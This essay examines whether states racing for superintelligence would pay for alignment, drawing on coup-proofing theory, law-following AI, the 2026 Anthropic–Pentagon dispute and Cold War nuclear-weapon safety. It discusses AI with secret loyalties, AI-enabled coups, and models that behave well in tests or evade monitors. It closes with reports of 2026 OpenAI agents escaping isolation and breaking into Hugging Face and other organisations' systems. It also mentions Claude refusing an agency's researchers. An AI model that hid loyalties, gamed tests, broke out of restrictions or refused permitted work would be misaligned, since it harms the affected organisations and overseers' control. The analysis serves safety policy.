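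| Laggard's programme | Value of care to the state ahead | Value of speed to the state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.90 × 90 − 0.10 × 100 = 71 | 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52 |
| Hasty | 0.65 × 90 − 0.35 × 100 = 23.5 | 0.85 × 60 − 0.15 × 100 = 36 |

The state ahead prefers to match the state behind, whether that means being careful or hurrying. But the ruler of the state behind prefers to hurry even if the state ahead does too, because hurrying is then worth −82 to him and being careful −90.5. Both states therefore hurry, and the winner has a 23% chance of losing control, compared with 5% if both were careful.

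If the laggard's ruler shared his country's view that losing control is three times as bad as defeat, he would be careful whatever the state ahead did, and the state ahead would then be careful too. In this example, the difference between one ruler's interests and his country's raises everyone's risk from 5% to 23%. The example leaves out the harm the laggard would suffer if the winner's AI escaped. Including that harm would make defeat worse and weaken the country's preference for being careful.

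## Who inside the state the AI would obey

The last example separated a ruler's interests from his country's, but it still assumed that the state's AI would obey him. It might instead obey the army, an agency, the law or the company that trained it. Calling an AI aligned doesn't settle whom it obeys, because the word only means that the AI does what its controllers intend.

Suppose a head of government orders an AI to read the private messages of opposition politicians.

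| Whom the AI obeys | What it does |
|---|---|
| The head of government | Reads the messages |
| The military chain of command | Reads them only if the order comes through the right commanders |
| An intelligence agency | Reads them only if the agency's director agrees |
| The law | Refuses unless the law allows it, for instance because a court has issued a warrant |
| The company that trained it | Refuses if the company's rules forbid political surveillance |

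The AI is aligned with its principal in every row, but the head of government can rely on it only in the first, which is the version his opponents would fear most.

Much of the technical work is the same whomever the AI is meant to obey. A training method that makes an AI obey a president could also make it obey a general. Everyone in the government therefore has some reason to fund methods that stop an AI from ignoring all of them, but they may disagree bitterly about whose orders it should follow.

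### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have faced a version of this problem for as long as they have had armies. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

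Rulers try to prevent coups through measures known as coup-proofing. They underfund the army, set up a second force to watch it, make it hard for commanders to talk to one another, or choose officers from groups that do well under the regime. Many of these measures also make the army worse at fighting foreign enemies. Muammar Qaddafi, who had taken power in a coup himself, deliberately kept Libya's army weak.

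McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual account leaves something out. A general who seizes power still has to deal with the country's enemies, so a dangerous enemy makes a coup less attractive. In their model, ruling is worth 1 to the general, death or prison is worth 0, and his present position is worth b. Attempting a coup costs him c. He attempts one if

(chance the coup succeeds − b) × chance the army beats the enemy > c

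The next table uses values from the paper's charts, with b at 0.25 and c at 0.30. The army is four times as strong as the ruler's guards, so a coup would succeed 80% of the time.

| | Weak enemy | Strong enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the army beats the enemy | 80% | 50% |
| General's gain from a coup, before its cost | 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44 | 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 |
| General's choice | Coup | Loyalty |

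If the ruler knows how strong the enemy is, he can always prevent a coup by giving the army few enough resources. Against the weak enemy, he has to cut the army's strength by almost half. If he does this and the enemy turns out to be strong, the army's chance of winning falls from 50% to 35%. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups happen when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the threat gives the general a large army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, uses it against the ruler.

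The people running a national AI programme would probably know more than their president about how close the rival was. They could get more computing resources by exaggerating the threat, and a president who believed them might give them more power than he would otherwise think safe.

The loyalty of the programme's leaders would also depend on whether the rival could still win. If it could, a faction that seized the programme would risk losing everything to a foreign state. But if superintelligence gave its controllers a decisive advantage, both the coup and the victory over the rival would be nearly certain. The gain from a coup would then be about 0.75, far outweighing its downsides, and no enemy would be strong enough to keep the leaders loyal, or a superintelligence with aims of its own.

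Human soldiers may overthrow the ruler they serve. An AI aligned to carry out only its ruler's orders would not try to take his place, so he could make it as strong as he liked. A ruler who fears his own generals should therefore value an obedient AI even more than the two-programme example implies. But everyone else in the government would have reason to stop him from getting one.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

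People who attempt coups have always needed helpers who can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. McMahon and Slantchev mention that a very large army may be hard to turn against its government because the plotters have to win over so many units. If those units were copies of one AI that obeyed the plotters, they would not need to be won over.

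Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could come to serve one person or a small group instead of the state. A head of state or company could openly build an AI workforce that answers only to him. A small group could have sole access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup or develop new weapons. Or someone could give an AI a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its official principal but actually serves somebody else. If such a system helped train its successors, it might pass on the loyalty, and the army could buy thousands of systems that all secretly answered to one person.

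A secret loyalty is as hard to test for as any other hidden aim, but someone put it there deliberately and may have left evidence, such as unusual training data or a record of who changed what. Inspectors therefore have more to look for than when a harmful goal arises by accident. However, the person responsible can also interfere with the inspection.

Katzke and Futerman worry about American democracy for a similar reason. If superintelligence gives its controllers a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it also gives them one over the rest of their own country. The controllers might be one company, one project leader or one part of the security establishment, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. This seems right, but only if a few people can give the orders. A system that acted only with the consent of several institutions would not give any one of them that power, although somebody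 would have to build it that way and make sure nobody changed it later.

Would-be dictators have the most to gain from an AI's personal obedience, but they may also be the least able to verify it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him and couldn't easily use people to check on it at the same time. An official programme can employ hundreds of testers and invite outside auditors, but a conspiracy can't do either without exposing itself.

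### An AI that obeys the law

One way to keep any faction from controlling the AI would be to make it refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Katzke and Futerman want an AI to have moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops a detailed version of this idea for AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. It argues that such an agent should serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law, unlike an "AI henchman", which would commit crimes for its principal. Under this proposal, the law would give AI agents duties without the rights of a person.

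Requiring AI agents to follow the law matters most when they work for a government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before a state gives agents government power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told to break it. Today, an official who wants something illegal done has to find people willing to do it, and a law-following AI would preserve that obstacle by refusing.

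O'Keefe first proposed law-following AI in a series of forum posts. Critics of *Law-Following AI 1* objected that few laws are worth building into an AI, and that an AI that does what people want will follow the good ones anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had only ever meant some defined set of rules, not all laws. The second objection seems to assume that the AI serves people in general. An AI that faithfully serves one president has no reason to follow a law the president wants to break.

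The technical objection is harder to answer. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts that an AI could have legal duties without being a legal person, but doubts that developers can keep it law-abiding. It might obey the law during an evaluation and break it once supervision weakens. Law-following is therefore no easier to verify than obedience to a person.

Somebody also has to decide what the law requires, often within minutes. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home. If experienced military lawyers can't say clearly whom a general should obey, an AI won't find the answer in the statutes. Its designers could tell it to accept the opinion of government lawyers, but then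 the president might get his way by choosing the lawyers. They could tell it to wait for a court to rule, but that would make it little use in an emergency. A rule to follow the law would work best when an order is flagrantly illegal, such as an order to arrest the legislature.

A law-following AI would also do little to protect foreigners, since a state's own laws usually let it spy on them and fight them. It would protect people at home from whoever gives the AI its orders, which is a different public good from global safety.

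A head of government might still want an AI that refuses to help with coups, because he can't be sure that he will always be the person giving the orders. Such an AI would protect him from plotters, as well as protecting the country if he tried to stage a coup himself. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that even powerful leaders have reason to support such safeguards while nobody knows who would benefit from a coup. A leader no longer has that reason once he is confident that he would be the one staging it.

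### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The company that trains an AI can also claim final authority over what it does. In 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable.

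On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, a label the government normally uses for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as retaliation against Anthropic for criticising the government in public. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal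 during a military operation could cost lives. The court found this fear reasonable. It also held that the law applied even if Anthropic meant no harm, though the dissenting judge disagreed on that point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

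The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That ban would be wider than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, so the two sides publicly describe their dispute differently.

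The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports one premise of the private-good argument, since the Pentagon clearly cares whether an AI will carry out its orders. The Pentagon also reasonably objects to letting a private company decide how an elected government may fight. But it did not welcome a warning about reliability. Anthropic argued that Claude should be kept out of fully autonomous weapons because it might endanger American soldiers and civilians, and the Pentagon insisted on making that judgement itself. It may be right to insist, but it would then need its own way to tell when an AI is too unreliable to use.

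The ruling could also discourage other developers from building in limits. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Companies will probably respond by making their models refuse less often, which would improve only the models' everyday obedience.

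### Whether factions would pay for alignment

Rivalry within a state could raise spending on alignment, because each faction wants protection against the others. It could also lower spending, because a faction won't pay to empower its opponents. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, two factions would each lose 100 if the AI escaped control, and the careful programme reduces the chance of that from 20% to 5%.

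| Whom the AI obeys | Value to the faction if control holds | Most it would pay for care |
|---|---|---|
| This faction alone | 100 | 0.15 × (100 + 100) = 30 |
| Both factions jointly | 50 | 0.15 × (50 + 100) = 22.5 |
| The other faction, which would treat it badly | −50 | 0.15 × (−50 + 100) = 7.5 |
| The other faction, which would destroy it | −100 | 0.15 × (−100 + 100) = 0 |

If the AI obeys only one faction, the two factions together would pay at most 37.5 for care, or 30 if the excluded faction expects to be destroyed. If they share control, they would pay up to 45. But sharing control also makes care a public good inside the state. If care costs 25, a faction with sole control would buy it, while neither of two factions sharing control would buy it alone. They would have to split the cost, which they could do through the national budget.

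An excluded faction does better still by stopping the programme, since its payoff is then 0 instead of an expected loss. It might vote against the programme's funding, go to court or leak the plans. This would reduce spending on alignment but also the danger from the state's own AI, so a low safety budget doesn't always indicate recklessness. In a race, though, the faction in charge may respond by hiding the programme from its opponents, which leaves fewer people able to check it.

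Rivalry between factions seems most likely to increase funding for verification. A method that finds hidden aims in an AI should be useful whether a rival faction planted them or they arose by accident in training. A legislature that feared the president might secretly control the AI, or a president who feared his generals might, could therefore fund research that also helped to prevent a loss of control. Rivalry does much less to encourage delay, the other demanding part of safety. A faction that worries about who controls the AI can be satisfied with a share of control, and may then be as keen as anyone to beat China.

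Democracies can more easily turn these suspicions into checks. An American president leaves office after at most two terms, and an opponent may then inherit an AI that obeys the office. That gives both parties some reason to want legal limits on it. Congress can withhold money and demand inspections, and courts can rule against the government, as one did for Anthropic. But the appeals court's decision shows how readily judges may defer to the executive on national security.

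An autocrat can choose whom the AI obeys. He has a very strong motive to make it obey him, because he might be killed if he loses power. He will be less interested in an AI that serves the state as an institution. Paine points out in *Crafting the Dictator's Military* that an army can abandon a dictator without a coup, by accepting the rule of outsiders who defeat him, and an AI loyal to the office would do the same. The autocrat is also likely to keep the system away from anyone who might change it, which would also keep it away from people who might notice a fault and be willing to tell him.

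An autocrat who distrusts the programme's staff might instead coup-proof it, for example by limiting its computing power or giving rival agencies separate systems to watch one another. That could make a loss of control less likely, particularly if the systems didn't share the same faults. It would also slow him down, but the rulers in McMahon and Slantchev's model accept that kind of disadvantage whenever their survival requires it. A secure autocrat, as China's leader appears to be, would have less need for these precautions.

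The difference between the two kinds of government could shrink during a race. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make a project hurried and secret, without public input. A democracy that built superintelligence this way would still have parties, courts and a legislature, but few of the people in them would know enough about the project to object.

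## What the nuclear powers paid for weapon safety

The Cold War is a partial test of the private-good argument. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build weapons that could also harm their owners, through theft, accident or a war that no leader had ordered. Both had selfish reasons to prevent that harm.

Nuclear safety measures differed in how much they benefited the state that owned the weapons. Coded locks gave political leaders control over the people who held the weapons. Designs that kept a bomb from exploding in a plane crash protected the owner's territory. Lower alert levels, and fewer officers with authority to launch, made an accidental war less likely, which helped the enemy as much as the owner. If states adopt safety measures according to how much they themselves benefit, they would have adopted coded locks and safer bomb designs early and lower alert levels late.

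### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The earliest American bombs didn't need built-in locks, because the military stored the nuclear core separately from the rest of the bomb. The vaults that held the cores had doors like a bank's, and nobody could enter them alone (Crawford, 2023). In the late 1950s the armed forces switched to sealed weapons, with the core permanently inside. These were quicker to use, but a thief or disobedient officer who got hold of one would have a complete bomb.

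Many of these weapons were in Europe. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 found allied fighter planes standing ready with American nuclear bombs, and little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might try to fire one.

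A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until somebody enters a code. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all the weapons in NATO commands, including those of American units. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains his order and a memorandum in which his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recommended an electromechanical lock for most bombs and longer-range missiles. Bombs that couldn't easily take one would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and the plugs would sit in safes that could destroy their contents.

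Kennedy chose the most comprehensive of five options for protecting nuclear weapons. Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million, less than 0.05% of a year's American defence spending, and take until August 1964. For $2.9 million, Kennedy could have protected only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft at high alert. By March 1963 the programme had the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

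The Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed the locks, arguing that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They had a point, since a locked weapon is useless if the code doesn't arrive. Wiesner replied that in an emergency the government could give the codes to American officers in the field, which would make the weapons as ready as before. But giving out the codes when war seemed close would leave the president with no more control than he had without the locks.

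### Eight zeros

The government was slower to lock the weapons that only Americans handled. In August 1963 officials put off a decision about locks for the Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos in the United States, until they had a feasibility report (Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963)).

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, says that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros, and that the crews knew it. But the Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual with instructions to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. This is strong evidence that crews didn't need a code from outside. The Air Force's statement might still be literally true, because nobody has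 ever fired a Minuteman in war. The switches controlled the launch equipment rather than the warhead, so they weren't strictly a permissive action link.

The change in 1977 came from an effort to save money. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, wanted to employ fewer Minuteman crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers on each shift sleep. That broke the rule that two people must always watch each other, and the command compensated with new panels that needed a code from higher authority. The president therefore got a real lock on these missiles 15 years after Kennedy's order, when the lock helped the Air Force cut costs.

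The same command resisted locks in its bombs for almost twenty years, and the Navy resisted locks for even longer. In 1990 the crew of a missile submarine needed an order from outside before launching, but not a code.

Permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, gave presidents the kind of control an obedient AI would give them, and they were cheap. But presidents got them quickly only for weapons that foreigners might seize. On other weapons, the locks implied distrust of American officers, who had enough influence to delay them.

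### Keeping a crashed bomb from exploding

In most nuclear weapons, a shell of ordinary explosive surrounds the core. To produce a nuclear explosion, the shell has to go off at several points at almost the same time, so that it squeezes the core evenly. A weapon is one-point safe if setting off the shell at any single point, as a bullet or a crash might, produces practically no nuclear yield.

American designers adopted this principle in the late 1950s, when sealed weapons made it necessary. They took it seriously enough to run dozens of tiny experiments on it during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. A design that is one-point safe because of its shape has few military drawbacks, but an added safety device can make a weapon unreliable. One submarine warhead, the W-47, relied on a wire in its core that a motor removed before use. The mechanism tended to jam, and by the mid-1960s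 the Navy had almost no confidence that the warheads would work. The designers spent four years trying to repair them before the Navy had to replace them all.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding at full power. An engineer from Sandia, the laboratory that designed the bombs' electrical systems, recalled that similar switches had moved by accident in more than thirty other incidents.

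In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The ordinary explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the village. Two years later another B-52 crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs went off. None of these six explosions produced a nuclear yield. That is encouraging, but a design with a one-in-ten chance of a nuclear yield in each explosion would still have had a 53% chance of producing none in all six.

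In spring 1968, Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits for American weapons.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| The ordinary explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million of a yield above 4 pounds of TNT |
| Normal storage and operation before launch | 1 in a billion per warhead over its lifetime |
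| Fire, crash or other abnormal conditions before launch | 1 in a million per accident |

Walske also required the nuclear design to provide one-point safety without a separate safety device. The limits were stricter than they look. Designers had often promised a risk of 1 in a million without saying whether they meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If each of 10,000 weapons had a 1 in a million risk of exploding, the chance of at least one explosion would be 1%. At 1 in a billion each, the chance would be 1 in 100,000.

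To meet the new limits, Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components to see how they would behave in an accident. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. Their remedy, developed by 1972, was to seal the parts that detonate the weapon behind a barrier with two switches, called strong links. One closes only when an operator enters the right signal, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. A third component, the weak link, is essential for detonation and is designed to fail in a fire before the strong links do.

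Tests and analysis indicated that fewer than one in a thousand accidents would defeat a single strong link. If the two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

### The delay in refitting older weapons

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons lacked it. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates Sandia's formal warning about the older bombs to the autumn of 1974. New weapons had delivery dates, but the older bombs had no such deadline. Stevens, who had run the laboratory's nuclear safety department, recalls that its staff treated those delivery dates as absolute requirements and, as far as he knew, never missed one.

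Officials responded to the warning by commissioning studies. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to refit some weapons, provided that this didn't interfere with buying new ones. Work on the Mark 28, one of the most widely used bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

Bob Peurifoy, who led the campaign for refits at Sandia, noted that the Air Force supported new safety devices only if they required no changes to existing aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. New weapons could meet these conditions, because designers could include the devices from the start and a civilian agency paid for them. Refits took bombs out of service and competed with new weapons for funds.

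The cost was modest by military standards. Refitting the Air Force's two most common bombs would have cost about $360 million, at a time when the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion equipping bombers with cruise missiles. If a nuclear explosion at an American air base would have cost the country $100 billion (an invented figure), the refit would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one by 0.36 percentage points.

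In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them. The director of one weapons laboratory later told senators in a closed hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had been different, but even this didn't lead to prompt refits.

Peurifoy and his colleagues briefed about 5,000 people between 1975 and 1990. Their breakthrough came in 1989, when Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard Peurifoy's concerns and took them to the energy secretary. After the dangers became public in 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the SRAM-A missiles, which worried the engineers most, from bombers on alert.

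Congress also asked Drell and two other physicists to investigate. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), found that only 52% of American weapons had the modern electrical safeguards, 22 years after Walske set his limits. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash and scatter plutonium. The panel was concerned that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade after people knew about them. It saw no technical reason for further delay on bombs and air-launched missiles.

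Safety sometimes reduced a weapon's military capability. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as ordinary explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. When the Navy planned the Trident II missile in 1983, using insensitive explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, reducing their yield, or giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's range. The Navy chose ordinary explosive. It also put the warheads around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate, although a safer propellant in that stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Cheney insisted the warhead was safe when properly deployed. The panel said the government lacked the data to know how well the missile met the standards, but did not declare it unsafe.

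Some critics think the government spent too much on weapon safety. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* claims that upgrades saved far fewer lives per dollar than other federal safety programmes. The group says that nobody is known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, except possibly clean-up crews. This is a reasonable objection to spending heavily to prevent small plutonium leaks. It is less persuasive about nuclear explosions, because a clean record proves little about the risk of a disaster, as the space shuttle showed.

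The delay is a problem for the private-good argument. An explosion in North Dakota would have harmed mostly Americans, so the United States had little reason to leave the problem to others. But the people near the bases bore the risk, and secrecy kept them from knowing much about it. The armed services would have lost money and readiness by reducing it.

### Alert levels and launch authority

Putting nuclear forces on high alert makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them in a surprise attack. But it also gives leaders less time to discover that a warning is false, and may make the enemy fear being attacked by surprise. Letting commanders launch without the president involves a similar trade-off. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they couldn't reach him. He knew that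 a foolish decision by a subordinate might start a war. President Kennedy left such arrangements in place, and President Johnson renewed them in 1964.

During the 1960s the United States also kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. It stopped after the Thule crash, more for military and diplomatic reasons than out of fear of accidental war. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had tried to end the flights in 1966 because missiles were making them less necessary. The accidents had also embarrassed the United States in front of its allies, and after Palomares, Spain had insisted that American aircraft stop carrying nuclear weapons over its territory.

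Bombers stayed armed on runways until September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took them off alert as the Cold War ended. He also withdrew most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from overseas. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps about a week later. As the race models predict, restraint became easier once each side had less to fear from the other. Even so, American land-based missiles are still ready to launch within minutes.

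The superpowers had earlier taken some steps that did not require them to give up any readiness. They set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents.

The American government tolerated much more risk from war than its standards allowed from weapon accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* discusses an official report that said expected deaths from an accidental detonation should not exceed the number of Americans killed by natural disasters each year. The article guesses that a nuclear catastrophe would occur about once a century, which would put the risk at 2,000 times the report's limit. That guess is only accurate to an order of magnitude, but even if it were 100 times too high, the risk would still be 20 times the limit.

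### The Soviet Union and Britain

Much less is public about Soviet weapons. Soviet leaders seem to have given up much readiness to keep control of them. In the early decades, they kept many warheads in storage under separate custodians, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Unlike American bombers, Soviet ones did not routinely stand on alert with nuclear weapons aboard. Later, the General Staff held codes that crews needed to launch missiles. In the early 1960s, American officials described PALs publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

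One would expect this from rulers who feared their own officers. Keeping warheads in storage also reduced the danger of accidents and unintended war, so other countries benefited from the Soviet leaders' distrust. But the Soviet Union did not consistently avoid risk. In 1986 an explosion in a missile tube sank the submarine K-219 in the Atlantic with its nuclear warheads aboard. Nobody can say with confidence how Soviet accident safety compared with America's, because most of the records are secret.

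Britain did less to control its officers. The Royal Navy objected to coded locks in the 1960s because they would imply that senior officers might defy orders, and its submarine crews can still launch without a code from London. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock. British prime ministers had little reason to fear a coup, and a small force at home offered fewer chances for theft than thousands of weapons spread across Europe.

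Britain also accepted a dangerous bomb to have one quickly. Violet Club, which entered service in 1958, contained so much uranium that crews filled its hollow core with steel balls to keep it from exploding in an accident. They had to drain the balls before a flight, and at least once the balls spilled onto the floor by mistake.

A minister confirmed in Hansard's *Nuclear weapon safety* that by 1990 Britain had a high-level safety committee that the American panel recommended as a model. But when a peer asked in 1991 whether Britain's new Trident warheads had the defects that the panel had found in American ones, the minister replied only that the government always took into account suggestions that could improve safety (Hansard, 1991).

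### Which kinds of safety came first

The American dates only partly fit the expected order of control, then accident safety, then shared safety.

| Measure | Developed or proposed | Adopted | Cost to the armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Late 1950s | Quickly in new designs; numerical standard in 1968 | Small if part of the design |
| Locks on NATO weapons | About 1960 | Ordered in 1962; some weapons still lacked them in 1974 | Weapons useless without a code |
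| Outside codes for Minuteman | By 1963 | 1977 | Negative, since they allowed smaller crews |
| No armed bombers in the air | By 1966 | 1968 | Some protection against surprise attack |
| Modern electrical safeguards | 1972 | 52% of weapons by 1990 | Small for new weapons, larger for refits |
| No armed bombers on runway alert | During the Cold War | 1991 | Slower response |

One-point safety came before the locks, and Minuteman crews needed no outside code until after the flights with armed bombers had ended. How much a measure burdened the people who had to carry it out seems to explain the timing better than who benefited from it. They accepted safety measures quickly when designers could build them into the next weapon, and resisted them when they meant changing existing weapons. Changes to alert levels and launch authority were the hardest to get because the military valued readiness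 most.

It usually took outside pressure to overcome the resistance. Congress and a new president pushed through the locks on weapons in Europe, accidents on allied soil helped to end the flights, and a senator and the press forced action on the SRAM-As. The benefit to the state was the same before and after this pressure, so that benefit alone can't have been enough to bring about the changes.

If AI follows the same pattern, states will readily adopt alignment methods they can include in the next model without delaying it. They will be slower to withdraw a model the army already relies on, or to wait for better tests while a rival catches up. In a secret programme, fewer outsiders would be able to press for either.

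### Why an AI is harder to make safe than a bomb

Engineers could burn one type of component a thousand times and learn how the next one would behave, because a bomb has no aims and won't behave well in a test in order to be deployed. A strong link doesn't look for ways around the person holding the code, so engineers could also combine two independent links, each with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, to reach 1 in a million. An AI might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, or look for ways around its monitors. Repeating a test may therefore add nothing, and two monitors might do no better than one.

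The Drell panel concluded that, even for bombs, nobody could confirm a risk of 1 in a million for every possible accident. In the late 1980s, faster computers let designers simulate an explosion in three dimensions for the first time, showing that some warheads were more dangerous than two-dimensional models had suggested. The panel recommended requiring developers to prove a weapon safe and having independent teams look for faults the developers had missed. Both ideas would suit AI, but AI developers have no theory of superintelligence comparable to what bomb designers had, or what physicists had when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

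The military also had time to learn. It recorded 31 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, and none caused a nuclear explosion. If one had, the country would almost certainly have survived to improve its designs, unless the explosion had set off a war. A state that lost control of a superintelligence might not survive to correct its mistakes.

The comparison with nuclear weapons understates the incentive to align AI in one respect. A bomb with poor electrical safeguards works just as well in a war as one with good safeguards, so preventing accidents gave generals almost no advantage in combat. Armed forces should want obedient AI more than they wanted safe bombs, because everyday disobedience would interfere with their work. But an AI that would disobey only in rare circumstances is more like the older bombs on alert, which seemed to work perfectly well while awaiting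 refits.

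## What AI companies did in 2026 when their systems disobeyed

Nobody has yet seen states race to build superintelligence, but several companies are racing one another to build more capable AI. In 2026, some of their systems broke into other organisations' computers. The companies' response is the closest available evidence of how much a developer under competitive pressure will give up to make its systems obey.

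### Break-ins at other organisations

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it never meant to release. It had cut many of them off from the internet and from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team noticed this in late May, but the leaders who handled a later security incident didn't understand its significance. That incident began on 4 July, when the models overloaded and disabled an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its tests.

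A week later, OpenAI agents that were stuck on a very hard cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers. They obtained some private data and credentials for Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, about ten days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face was investigating at its own expense. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) offered help with the investigation and access to its restricted cybersecurity capabilities, but didn't mention compensation.

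Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the country's national health data portal in June, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI began broadly reviewing its agents' actions only after the Hugging Face attack, so Australia probably waited at least three weeks to hear from the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September.

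Agents made close to 30 edits to a very small chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). In June, the moderators of a German wiki were deleting pages that agents had left. Researchers quoted in another Fortune (2026) article found that this activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. They inferred that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the problem and intervened, but the company apparently kept quiet about it. The foundation that runs Wikipedia suspects that millions of automated requests from OpenAI's agents contributed to an outage in May (Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026)).

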